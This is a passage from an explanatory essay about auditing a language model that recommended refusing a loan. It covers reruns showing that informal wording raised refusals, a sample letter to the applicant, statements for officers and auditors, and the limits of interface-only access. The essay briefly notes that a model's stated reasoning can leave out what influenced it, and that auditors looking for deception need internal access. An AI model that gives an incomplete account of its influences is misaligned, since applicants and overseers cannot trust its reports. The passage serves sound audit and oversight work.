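| As she sent it | 90 |
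| Letter in formal English with the same facts | 40 |
| Letter with as many changes, but still informal | 88 |
| Existing repayments of 500 euros instead of 780, with the other figures adjusted | 12 |
| Employment gap of one month instead of eleven | 86 |

Her repayments and her wording both affected the recommendation. The lender can defend considering her repayments but not her informal English, so it discards the recommendation. It gives her figures and a short factual note about the gap to an officer who has seen neither the letter nor the recommendation. The lender's written policy limits total repayments to 40% of take-home pay. Hers would be 41%, and the officer refuses the loan. The lender also checks that it refused 97 of the last 100 applicants whose repayments would have been between 40% and 42%, and that it recorded a reason for each of the three exceptions.

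It can now truthfully write to her:

> We have refused your application for 15,000 euros. With this loan, your total repayments would be 1,070 euros a month, which is 41% of your take-home pay and above our limit of 40%. A loan with repayments of up to 260 euros a month, or about 13,400 euros on the same terms, would be within the limit, but we would still have to assess it. A language model first read your form, letter and credit record and recommended refusal. Our tests showed that both your repayments and the wording of your letter affected its recommendation. We do not think wording should count, so we set the recommendation aside, and an officer who had not seen it made the decision from your figures. You can correct your information, give us your view and ask for a review.

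The first paragraph comes from her figures and the lender's policy, so the lender can stand by the suggested amount without predicting what a model would do. The second paragraph comes from the logs and the repeated runs. It embarrasses the lender, but without it the woman would not know how the model treated her letter.

The officer and the auditor need different statements. The figures for past applications and planted errors are invented as well.

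| Reader | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| First officer | Do not rely on this recommendation, because refusals fell from 90 to 40 when we reworded the letter. | Repeated runs, with the informal rewrite as a control |
| Second officer | Her income and repayments match her bank statements. | A person's check of the documents |
| Auditor | This is what the model received, did and wrote, and what each officer did afterwards. | Complete logs |
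| Auditor | Across 300 past applications, formal wording lowered refusals by 12 percentage points. | Paired runs of each application, with controls |
| Auditor | Officers caught 10 of 50 planted errors. | A test of human review |
| Auditor | Removing the direction for informal writing from the activations lowered refusals. | An intervention, with random directions as a control |

Several sentences that might appear in such a file should come out.

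| Sentence to strike out | Reason |
|---|---|
| The model recommended refusal because your repayments were too high. | It leaves out the wording of the letter. |
| High repayments account for 60% of the recommendation. | The share depends on which replacement text the lender chose. |
| Your employment gap played no part. | The test was too small to rule out an effect. |
| The model's reasoning never mentions your English, so it did not matter. | Models often leave out what influenced them. |
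| The model thought you were poorly educated. | A text description of its activations is only a lead to test. |
| You would not have repaid the loan. | Exceeding the limit does not show this. |
| Our system treats all applicants equally. | The lender tested only some of the possible differences. |

The sentence about the employment gap is the easiest to get wrong, because 90 and 86 refusals look almost the same. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is approximately

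$$0.04\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times0.10}{100}+\frac{0.86\times0.14}{100}}\approx0.04\pm0.09$$

The longer gap could therefore have raised the refusal rate by up to 13 percentage points or lowered it by up to 5. The lender can say that it found no clear effect in 100 runs of each version, but it would need more runs to estimate the effect more precisely.

### When the lender has only an interface

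If the lender uses the model through a provider's interface, the letter to the woman doesn't have to change. It relies only on records, repeated runs and an officer's decision, none of which requires access to the model's weights.

The auditor's file omits the last statement because the lender can't read or change activations. If the provider supplies a similar result, the lender must present it as the provider's finding and say whether anyone else has checked it. If the lender has only a summary of the model's reasoning, the file should label it as a summary.

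These losses matter most when an auditor suspects something that ordinary testing may not reveal. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that external tests are a useful first step, but that evaluators looking for behaviour such as deception need access to the model's internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) takes a similar view, and adds that even full access doesn't guarantee a good audit. Auditors may lack money or expertise, have a conflict of interest, or see only what the company chooses to disclose. A refused loan applicant rarely needs this kind of investigation, but a supervisor responsible for a model that thousands of lenders use might well need it.

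A more immediate problem for the lender is that the provider can change or withdraw the model. If that happens before the woman complains, nobody can repeat the five tests or run new ones. The lender should negotiate notice of any change and access to a fixed version for as long as applicants can complain. If the provider won't agree, the lender should run the tests before it sends a refusal, which means 500 runs for this application, and keep every output.
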